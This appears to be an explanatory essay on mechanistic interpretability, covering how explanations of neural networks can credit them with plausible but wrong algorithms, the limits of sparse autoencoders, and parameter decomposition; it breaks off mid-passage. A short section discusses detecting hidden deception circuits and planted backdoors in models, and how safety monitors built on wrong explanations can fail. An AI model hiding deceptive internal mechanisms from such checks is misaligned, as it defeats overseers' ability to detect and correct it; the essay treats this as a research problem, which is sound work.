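# Mechanistic interpretability as a projection onto human concepts, and the risk of crediting models with plausible but wrong algorithms

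## Reading algorithms out of neural networks, and how the reading can go wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Developers don't write this computation themselves. They choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. The finished network comes with no account of how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as reverse engineering what networks have learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

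That aim requires a description that is true of the network and that a person can follow. Critics worry about cases where no description meets both requirements. A network may compute with variables that people have no words for, and researchers who use familiar words anyway may describe a sensible algorithm that the network does not run.

### Transformers, features and circuits

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to what is already there:

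h_next = h + F(h)

Here h stands for the numbers that reach the layer and F for what the layer computes from them. To compute F, the layer first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens' lists, then uses a small network called the multilayer perceptron to rework each token's list separately. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input.

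Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the additions out in full. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the activation after L layers is

h_L = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_1) + … + F_L(h_(L−1))

This is largely why transformers look tempting to take apart. A researcher can ask how much layer 7 contributed to an answer and subtract that contribution. But the formula gives no equally simple way to divide up the reasons for the contribution, because layer 7 computed it from the sum of everything before it. F is also nonlinear, so a small change early on can alter every later term. The network's *true dynamics* are this whole computation, from input to output.

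People cannot read an algorithm directly from a thousand raw numbers. Single neurons are also poor units of analysis, because one neuron often responds strongly to several things that people consider unrelated. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties or variables that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers φ, the same length as h. The product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and the whole activation is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α is the strength of one feature on the current input.

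According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than its activations have entries. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. For example, an activation vector with two entries can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, the dot products of the vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values gives the correct strengths. If two features are on at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their real strength. Superposition works well only when few features are on at once. Sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for finding feature directions, assume that this is the case.

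Parts of this working picture may be false. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, and the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* lists the assumptions that features are single numbers and that a linear product recovers them. Bushnaq also argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations.

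A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers look for the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention stage) that produce this answer, replace the activity of everything else with averages, and check whether the remaining circuit still predicts "Mary". Changing internal values while the network runs and observing the output is called an *intervention*. A circuit together with an account of what each part contributes amounts to an algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, credits Chris Olah and his collaborators, who began the circuits programme, with requiring that such an account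 hold up under interventions.

### The argument

The criticism runs in five steps.

1. The true dynamics need not be built from human concepts. Training selects for good outputs, and a step that no person could name serves as well as one that everybody could.
2. Researchers who use feature-based methods report the part of the computation that nameable features capture. The remainder goes into features without labels, or into an error term.
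3. People accept the resulting explanation largely because it makes sense.
4. The checks that follow cover a limited range of inputs, the *tested distribution*.
5. A *spurious algorithm*, one that fits the observations but is not what the network runs, can therefore pass.

Critics who call interpretability a projection onto human concepts are referring to the second step. They use "projection" partly as a metaphor. In geometry, projecting a vector onto a plane keeps the component that lies in the plane and discards the rest. The critics' complaint is that interpretability similarly keeps the part of a computation that human vocabulary can describe and discards the rest.

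The conclusion is only that a spurious algorithm *can* pass, and the five steps don't establish how often one does. The support given for each step also varies considerably.

Doubts about whether neural networks follow human concepts are mostly theoretical so far. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes the belief that AI reasoning runs on specific processes humans can grasp as only an assumption. The 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that a network works entirely by manipulating directions in superposition, and that people can interpret those directions. The first could be true even if many of the directions matched nothing a person would find interpretable. *Renormalization Redux*, a proposal to import methods from physics, likens networks to large collections of shallow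 heuristics that interact somewhat randomly, rather than to exact programs. If that is right, even a researcher with perfect concepts might look for a clean algorithm where there is none. None of these texts reports measurements, but they make the first step credible, and it needs little more support because it claims only that the dynamics *need not* follow human concepts.

The claim about feature methods is too strong if taken literally. A sparse autoencoder finds directions from the statistics of activations, without being given a list of human concepts. Human concepts come in through the way researchers define and label features. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may be specific to machines and have no natural human description, but they use "feature" for representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts, and they observe that most research stays with concepts people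 readily understand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers interpret a feature from text samples on which it is active, a procedure that is in itself independent of how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

An interpretation can also describe a network at the wrong level of detail. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the finest detail a network has learned to resolve from the cutoffs analysts impose when they choose a dictionary size or sparsity level. In its example, a larger autoencoder splits one "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Both versions are readable, but the analyst's choice of size does not determine whether the network itself works with scientists or with Einstein. *Renormalization Roadmap* (March 2025), an earlier text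 from the same circle, comes close to describing interpretation as a projection onto human concepts. In its account, an interpretation that departs from the network's own way of abstracting has either added "human-centric abstractions" or lost structure.

The complaint that people accept explanations because they look right predates this work. Saliency maps, once a popular form of explanation, are heat maps that mark the pixels an image classifier is sensitive to. Barez and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that hardly depends on what the network learned can still highlight the dog in a picture and persuade the viewer. Features can be misread in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how researchers who thought a feature meant "God" might find it active on any vaguely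 religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to religion.

The point about limited inputs has the most direct experimental support. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers often compute a simplified model of a network from its activations on one collection of inputs, so the result depends on that collection. They found some simplified models that matched the original closely on familiar data but diverged from it on other data. The argument has no obvious single author and appears in several sources, written over some years by people with rather different aims.

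### An addition model

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, but researchers study it only on sums without carrying, such as 23 + 45. They propose that its algorithm is to add each column separately and keep the last digit of each result, which fits every sum they try.

| Sum | Network's answer | Separate columns |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 68 | 68 |
| 31 + 52 | 83 | 83 |
| 27 + 64 | 91 | 81 |
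| 58 + 36 | 94 | 84 |

The researchers never see the lower half of the table. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 1,980 involve no carrying in either column. The proposed rule and real addition agree on all 1,980 and disagree on all of the other 6,120, so even testing every pair without carrying cannot distinguish the rule from addition.

Looking inside the network may not help. Suppose that the network has a component that computes the carry. The carry is zero on every tested sum, so in the simplest case that component holds the same value throughout. A method that searches activations for variation finds nothing there. Replacing the component's activity with its average over the tested sums changes nothing, so the answer stays the same. The researchers conclude, on what looks like causal evidence, that the component plays no part in addition. The things they do find are real.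 The network may well have directions for the units digit and the tens digit, and the labels on them may be correct.

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that interventions can put a network into states that none of the tested inputs produce. If researchers run 23 + 45 and swap in the internal representation of the 9 from 20 + 49, the network should compute 23 + 49 and answer 72, whereas adding each column separately would give 62. The swap would show that the spurious rule is wrong, even though neither original sum involves carrying. But researchers who believe that columns never interact have no particular reason to try it.

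### Three kinds of error

The column rule illustrates one way an explanation can be wrong. There are two others, which require different evidence and remedies, and discussions of "illusions" in interpretability often mix them up.

An *extrapolation error* occurs when the network never ran the proposed algorithm and the algorithm gives wrong predictions on new inputs. The column rule is an example, at least if the network computes a carry on every sum and the carry was zero on the tested ones. One sum with a nonzero carry is enough to expose the error, but the researcher must know to try that kind of input.

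A *substitution error* occurs when the proposed algorithm matches the network's output on every input but is not how the network works. Suppose the adding network has memorised all 8,100 answers. The explanation "it adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens" would still predict every output correctly, so testing more sums could not reveal that it is wrong.

Researchers have reason to think that ordinary tests leave room for such substitutions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from a result by Méloux and colleagues that a behaviour need not have a unique mechanistic explanation under the field's own criteria. The study varied seven defensible choices of analysis and obtained different circuits. A functional measurement showed that these circuits are not interchangeable, so they are not the same explanation in different notation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*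 (2026) describes a similar problem with features, several of which can appear to influence the same behaviour with no principled way to identify the true cause.

A model's mistakes are a better test of whether a proposed algorithm is the one it uses than its correct answers are. Every method that can add gives the same answer to 27 + 64, so agreement on right answers is weak evidence of a shared method. Wrong answers usually differ more from one method to another, so agreement on them is stronger evidence. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, applied this idea to circuits for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small. They replaced everything outside each circuit with its average activity and compared each circuit's answers with those of the full model. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the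 model answers correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it gets wrong. One of these circuits came from training against the model's full output distribution, so a poor choice of target does not explain the gap.

The outputs differ on some prompts, so this is not a pure substitution, but it shows how a score based on success can hide the difference. A milder reading is that the circuits are part of the mechanism and the mistakes come from parts the researchers left out. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

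A *scope error* occurs when the mechanism is real but matters only on the tested inputs. For example, an adding network might have one route that adds columns separately, a slower one that handles carries, and an internal switch between them. Researchers who study only carry-free sums would find the column route and describe it correctly, but they would be wrong to present it as how the network adds all sums.

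Language models seem to have several routes to one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) collects evidence of multiple mechanisms in tasks including arithmetic, factual recall and indirect object identification. In its own experiments, circuits found on one variant of a task sometimes reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on another variant and shared few connections with the circuits found there. Its proposed method groups examples that the model appears to process alike, then looks for one circuit per group. These groups are hypotheses that further tests may overturn, but the results support the warning in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Researchers can avoid the scope error without any new findings by stating that distribution.

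An extrapolation error and a scope error look the same from the outside, because in both cases somebody predicts 81 and the network answers 91. But they call for different responses. A column rule that the network never used should be discarded, whereas a real column route is worth keeping, and the open question is what switches it on.

### What depends on it

For many uses, it matters little if an explanation of a model's internals is wrong. An engineer might use a simplified explanation to fix a fault, and if the fault stays fixed on the inputs that customers send, the explanation doesn't need to be correct.

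Barez and colleagues list the safety problems for which they think researchers most need mechanistic methods, including detecting intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs anyone has evaluated. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. If testers could stage the situation they fear, they would have less need of an explanation, because they could watch what the model does. Explanations are therefore most valuable for situations that nobody can stage beforehand, but nobody has checked the explanations in those situations.

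Each kind of error causes a different problem. Suppose researchers explain a model's refusals by a mechanism that recognises harmful intent. If the mechanism really responds to certain phrasings, predictions based on the explanation fail when someone words a request differently. If it recognises intent only in conversations that resemble the tests, the explanation does not predict refusals in other conversations. Substitution is harder to notice because the predictions about outputs are all correct. But a monitor built on the explanation would track a variable that the model does not use, and an engineer who edits that variable to make the model safer may change nothing, or change something else.

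Incomplete coverage is especially a problem for negative findings. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. The report may be accurate even if there is such a circuit in the other 70 per cent. They recommend stating the coverage along with the claim. They do not think this problem makes interpretability futile, and they cite models with deliberately planted backdoors, where researchers have used activations to detect bad behaviour that standard tests miss. Such detection can succeed even when a full explanation would still be in doubt, partly because it does not require a complete algorithm.

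Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for understanding in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They judge most work in mechanistic interpretability to be descriptive, and hold that we can be more confident in a theory when it correctly predicts data nobody has yet seen. They want to predict how training will turn out, but the standard also applies to inputs. Greenspan and colleagues want something stronger, a bound on how much the detail an analyst discards can affect the model's behaviour. For the adding network, that detail is the carry. A bound computed over the 1,980 tested sums would put the carry's effect at zero, but the carry changes the answer to 27 + 64 by ten.

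## What a sparse autoencoder captures of a model and what it misses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, meaning a candidate feature that nobody has named yet. The technique is older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

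Many explanations of language models start from SAE latents, so the SAE's faults carry over into those explanations. An SAE leaves out part of each activation, and it may divide the rest into units that the model does not use. Both faults can arise before anyone labels a latent.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, the encoder computes the strengths of m latents, where m is usually much larger than n:

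f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

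The number λ sets how much weight training gives to sparsity relative to accuracy. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, called L0. But Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that training needs a differentiable penalty, so designers use a substitute. The usual substitute is the sum of the strengths, called the L1 penalty. Designers normally fix the directions at length one, because otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

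The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate the strength of every feature and drop weak features altogether, even though a weak feature may still affect what the model does. Suppose an activation is exactly s times one dictionary direction. If the SAE gives that latent strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 when s is below λ/2.

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation x is a projection if the active latents have the best possible strengths. Let D be the matrix of the active latents' directions and f their strengths. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) gives the condition that the best f must meet, Dᵀ(x − Df) = 0. The leftover error is then perpendicular to every active direction, so the reconstruction Df is the orthogonal projection of x onto the space those directions span. For example, if the dictionary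 consists of the three coordinate axes and the SAE may use two of them, it turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 2, 0).

A real SAE only approximates this. Its encoder estimates the strengths in one pass, and the L1 penalty shrinks them. The active latents also change from one input to the next, so the SAE doesn't project everything onto a single plane. This is also not yet a projection onto human concepts, because nobody has labelled the directions.

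In the small example, the missing 1 accounts for one fourteenth, or about 7 per cent, of the squared length of (3, 2, 1). That figure doesn't measure how much the missing part matters, because a later layer might ignore the third entry or multiply it by a hundred.

### How much of the model survives

The direct check is to put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the rest of the model run, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Researchers measure this with the model's loss, where lower is better. A common score, loss recovered, compares three losses:

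(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explains that an SAE scores 0 per cent if it always outputs zeros, which wipes out the activation entirely, and 100 per cent if it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

SAEs do very well on this score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists values from about 98 to 99.7 per cent for the open model Gemma-2-2B. In one series, a hundredfold increase in training data raised the score only from 99.5 to 99.7. These SAEs were not very sparse, with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 latents active at a time. The study also found that good scores do not guarantee that a second training run will produce the same features.

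The scale makes SAEs look better than they are because wiping out a whole layer damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed measuring instead how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of the model with the SAE inserted. With an SAE of 16 million latents inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

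Both scores can describe the same result. The small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has a loss of 2.71, and it had reached 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training. Suppose that wiping out a layer raised the loss to 10. An SAE that left the model at 2.84 would then recover 98.2 per cent of the loss but undo nearly three quarters of the training.

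A low loss doesn't prove that the copy is faithful either. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a standard design that keeps 64 latents active raised the loss by 0.10. The study's own design lowered it by 0.20, so the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. An exact copy would have left the loss unchanged, so the SAE must have changed something that the model computes.

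Reconstruction error can also mislead because some models have one direction in which activations take enormous values. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction holds 77.6 per cent of the variance in the activations tested in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so it leaves only 4.7 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but it leaves 20.8 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained. For Gemma-2-9B the two figures are 6.7 and 21.7 per cent.

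Even an accurate average of reconstruction error does not show which information an SAE preserves. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal sparsity while each preserves something the other damages. For example, one SAE might reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), while another reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. But for the first activation, a later layer that depends on the first entry would get the correct value of 1 from the second SAE and 0.5 from the first.

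The SAE's error has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its size. Some of this predictable part may consist of features that the SAE has not yet learned, which a larger dictionary could capture. The part that no linear function predicts seems to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it do worse, yet it accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. A more careful search for the best feature strengths reduced this part only very slightly, which suggests that the encoder's one-pass estimate is not the main cause.

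So the model uses some of what the SAE leaves out, and this kind of dictionary has trouble expressing it. These measurements support the second step of the critics' argument, that the method reports only part of the computation. They show that sums of a few fixed directions describe the missing part badly, but not that it is alien to human thought.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

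Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activations perfectly and still miss how the model computes. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which help describe the statistical structure of the activations at some layer, from *features of the model*, the variables around which the model's computation is organised. One way to look for features of the activations is to seek the shortest description of those activations. For features of the model, they suggest seeking the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible.

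A standard SAE trains on activations from one place in the network. Its loss depends on the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, but not on what later layers do with them. It therefore finds features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. The Apollo researchers describe four ways the two can differ.

Activations can reflect structure in the data that the model's computation never uses. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y, but y equals x² throughout the available data. The activations then lie on a curve, and an SAE will learn latents that follow the curve. A researcher might conclude that the network works with one quantity and computes x + x². That account predicts 6 for the input (2, 0), but the network outputs 2. The extrapolation error begins in the SAE's dictionary, before anyone has proposed an algorithm.

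The SAE can also divide a real structure differently from the model. Imagine a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might assign each one a tiny segment, while the model uses 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and very fine on a few stretches that matter for its task. Both dictionaries reconstruct the curve well, and the activations alone don't show which stretches matter. The Apollo researchers report that SAEs trained on the earliest activations of GPT-2 small produce a set of latents like this for a token's position in the text.

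By-products of a calculation can look like features as well. Neural networks often approximate a smooth function with several simple pieces. Three ReLU neurons, for example, can give x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 the neurons hold (3, 2, 1), and the weighted sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer uses only that sum. Adding (2, −1, 0) to the neurons' values leaves the sum unchanged, because 2 − 2 = 0. But an SAE has to reproduce all three numbers, so it uses latents to represent differences that don't affect the sum. One of them might be active whenever x is greater than 2. The label "x is greater than 2" would correctly describe when that latent is active, but no later step uses that variable.

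A reader who knows the next layer's weights would spot this at once, so the Apollo researchers scale the example up. In the larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each, so the groups overlap. Each function has its own ten-dimensional space, in which perhaps one direction matters. An SAE would return many directions from each space, and they would look meaningful because they are active on the right subtask. The problem would become apparent only when someone tried to work out how these latents interact with the next layer.

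### The coloured shapes

The remaining case needs the least machinery. Suppose a model represents objects that are either blue or red and either square or circular. Each property has its own direction of length one, all four directions are at right angles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A blue square then produces the activation

x = blue + square

which has length √2, or about 1.41.

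One dictionary has separate latents for blue, red, square and circle. It reconstructs the blue square with two latents at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary has a latent for each combination. Its "blue square" direction is (blue + square)/√2, which has length one, so it reconstructs the same activation with one latent at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the losses differ only in the penalty, and training pushes the autoencoder toward the composed latents. Penalizing the number of active latents would have the same effect, because the second dictionary uses one and the first uses two.

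Changing λ does not help, because it multiplies both penalties. The advantage of composed latents grows with the number of properties: an object with nine independent properties incurs a penalty of 9 with separate latents and 3 with a composed one. The size of the dictionary limits composition. Five colours and three shapes need eight separate latents but fifteen composed ones, so a larger dictionary makes it easier for the SAE to learn latents that differ from the model's own variables.

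The experimental evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used five colours and three shapes and reported that SAEs learned composed features. In the comments, a reader showed that the way one of the datasets was built made the diagonals its natural directions. The post's author agreed that the true features of that dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not really got them wrong. This weakens the experiment, and it is a warning for the whole subject that the author was mistaken about the features of data they had made themselves.

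The choice of latents affects how well an SAE reconstructs new inputs. Suppose the SAE's training data contains blue squares, red squares and blue circles but no red circles. The composed dictionary has one latent for each of these three combinations, and it reconstructs all the training data perfectly. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so its best approximation of a red circle is an equal mix of "red square" and "blue circle". This reconstruction is half red, half blue, half square and half circular, and it has only half the squared length of the original activation. Red and blue are equally strong in it, so a later layer that compares them finds no difference. The original model can represent a red circle correctly because it has one direction for red and another for circle.

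### Concepts that are not single directions

Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) design assumes something about how concepts lie in the space of activations, and an SAE may miss a concept entirely if the concept doesn't fit that assumption. A ReLU latent switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds some level, so it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU latents work the same way, but with a learned threshold. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents and sets the others to zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that flat boundaries can separate, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of dimensions.

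An SAE's design can also create geometry that is not in the model. Costa and Tolooshams analysed SAEs that use the same directions to encode and decode, with no other adjustments. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training pushes latents that are active together towards right angles. Two related concepts that overlap in the model might therefore be perpendicular in the SAE's dictionary. SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M behaved as the analysis predicted, and designs with more freedom in the encoder preserved more of the overlap. Researchers should check how much of the angle between two latents the SAE imposed before using that angle to draw conclusions about the model.

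Some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. If no such split exists, the feature is irreducible.

Their best-known example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Suppose Monday is at angle zero and each day adds a seventh of a turn. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate is different for every day, but it puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Both coordinates are needed to place each day between its neighbours. Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models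 use them to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Friday.

An SAE can rebuild seven points on a circle with seven latents, one for each day of the week, and only one needs to be active at a time. Each latent would have an obvious and correct label. But a researcher who started from these labels might describe the model's calculation as a table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and a number of days to add, when the model may be working with an angle. Both descriptions give the same answers to all 49 questions but differ on what lies between two days. Engels and colleagues found that the circle in Mistral 7B does represent time as continuous.

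They found the circles with SAEs, though, by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. The SAE had preserved the circle but spread it across many latents.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern across SAE designs. It looked at concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year, which form curved surfaces or lines, called manifolds, in the model Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's answers smoothly, so the curves are not only patterns in the data. An SAE could represent such a curve with a small fixed group of latents that spans the space it lies in, or it could break the curve into pieces, with a separate latent for each.

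Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None achieved the compact solution. They ended up in between, with many partly redundant latents that each covered a region of the curve, which the researchers call dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which became active once every ten years, and others for the decade. For days of the week, the designs divided the same space differently, as their built-in assumptions would suggest.

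Critics complain that retrained SAEs contain different latents, that changing one latent often has poor effects on the model, and that individual latents are hard to label. Bhalla and colleagues offer a partial defence. If a concept is a curve and each latent covers a piece of it, different sets of latents can cover the curve equally well, and pushing an activation along one piece moves it off the curve. The fault would then lie in reading latents one by one. The defence is reasonable, and they support it by recovering known curves from latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they concede that such grouping after the fact is unreliable, and that latents inspected in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there. The second concession matters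 because most of the practical appeal of SAEs was that one could inspect latents in isolation.

A latent in a standard SAE has a single number for how strongly a concept is present, which leaves out where and how the concept appears. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, replaced the number with a function over the input. When a handwritten digit moved across a series of images, the standard SAE kept switching to different latents, while the new one kept the same latents and shifted their positions. So far they have shown this only for images, not language models.

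### Other levels of description

Some readers thought the Apollo argument did not fully support its conclusion. One commenter replied that a dictionary that divides things differently from the model is often still useful, and that the difference may even be an advantage, because people like to examine a calculation at several levels. For example, if an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can add up their effects to get the effect of red. The commenter also argued that the model uses neither "red" nor "red square" but its own language, which the researcher has to translate, though not necessarily word for word.

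One of the Apollo authors replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons. Neurons describe the activations without error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them, "broken down differently", yet nobody considers that an explanation. If researchers must study the later computation to put the right features together, they are doing the work that the decomposition was supposed to do. The commenter responded that people can understand "red square" but not neuron 1,407, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a great achievement, even without knowing how it structures them.

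The Apollo author and the commenter are largely arguing about different goals. Composed latents are enough to tell whether a model represents an object as red, but not to predict what the model will do with a previously unseen red circle. The commenter's sum over "red square" and "red circle" works only if the dictionary contains both, which depends on the data. The Apollo author has the stronger argument about the risk of crediting a model with the wrong algorithm.

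The commenter did have a good answer to two of the four cases. Structure that the model never uses and the by-products of computing x² don't affect the model's output, so a method that accounts for effects on the output could ignore both. *End-to-end SAEs* work this way, because researchers train them to preserve the model's final output instead of the activation. The composed latents are a harder problem, since a "blue square" latent preserves the output perfectly and is still sparser.

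End-to-end training has its own weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues tried it with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders did well when evaluated under their training objective but less well under a different one, and their latents were less coherent than the components the study obtained by decomposing the model's weights.

### Decomposing the weights

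A network's weights, or parameters, and its architecture together determine its whole computation. Another reason to start from the weights, according to the interpretability company Goodfire, is that SAEs do not explain why features have the geometry they do. Researchers have tried a series of methods for splitting the weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Its successor, which Bushnaq and colleagues call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first in the series to be applied to a complete language model.

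VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how far an activation points along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. A second network estimates which pieces are necessary for each token, and training pushes it to mark as few as possible. Turning off any combination of the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly, should not change the model's output. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

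Bushnaq and colleagues show why a weaker test is not enough by constructing a fake explanation. It has one piece for each text in the training data, which produces the model's output on that text and is marked as necessary only there. This explanation reproduces every output perfectly with one piece at a time, but it is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the model. It fails the stricter test because turning on the pieces for other texts ruins the output. The test should count against composed features in a similar way, since a piece made for blue circles would also respond to the blue in a blue square.

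The model in the study is tiny by current standards, with 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary for each token. When the researchers allowed two to eight times as many pieces as in the smallest run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, in contrast, kept using more entries as their dictionaries grew. The analyst's choice of size usually determines whether a model appears to work with a general concept such as "scientist" or a specific one such as "Einstein", but with VPD it did not.

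VPD also found pieces that cross the boundaries between the model's components. Several attention heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, accounts for this behaviour in all of them. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour across the heads. A researcher who studied each head separately would have described one mechanism as several.

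The decomposition is still far from complete. With all the pieces on and only the remainder left out, the loss matches that of a model trained with 82 per cent of the original compute. This figure falls to 27 per cent when unnecessary pieces are turned down at random, and to between 8 and 12 per cent under most methods of keeping only the necessary pieces. That may still be better than the 10 per cent for GPT-4, because the SAE there replaced only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

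The results under deliberate attack are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved when an optimiser searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output had little to do with the original. Some of those pieces must therefore matter, at least in unusual combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an attacker can always add up tiny amounts of interference from unused parts, but they admit that they do not know how much robustness is enough. They also saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along v or against it.

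The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described its method, VPD, as more or less ready for models that people care about. Later results count against that. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model several texts on which a piece of the matrix is active and one on which it is not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.20.

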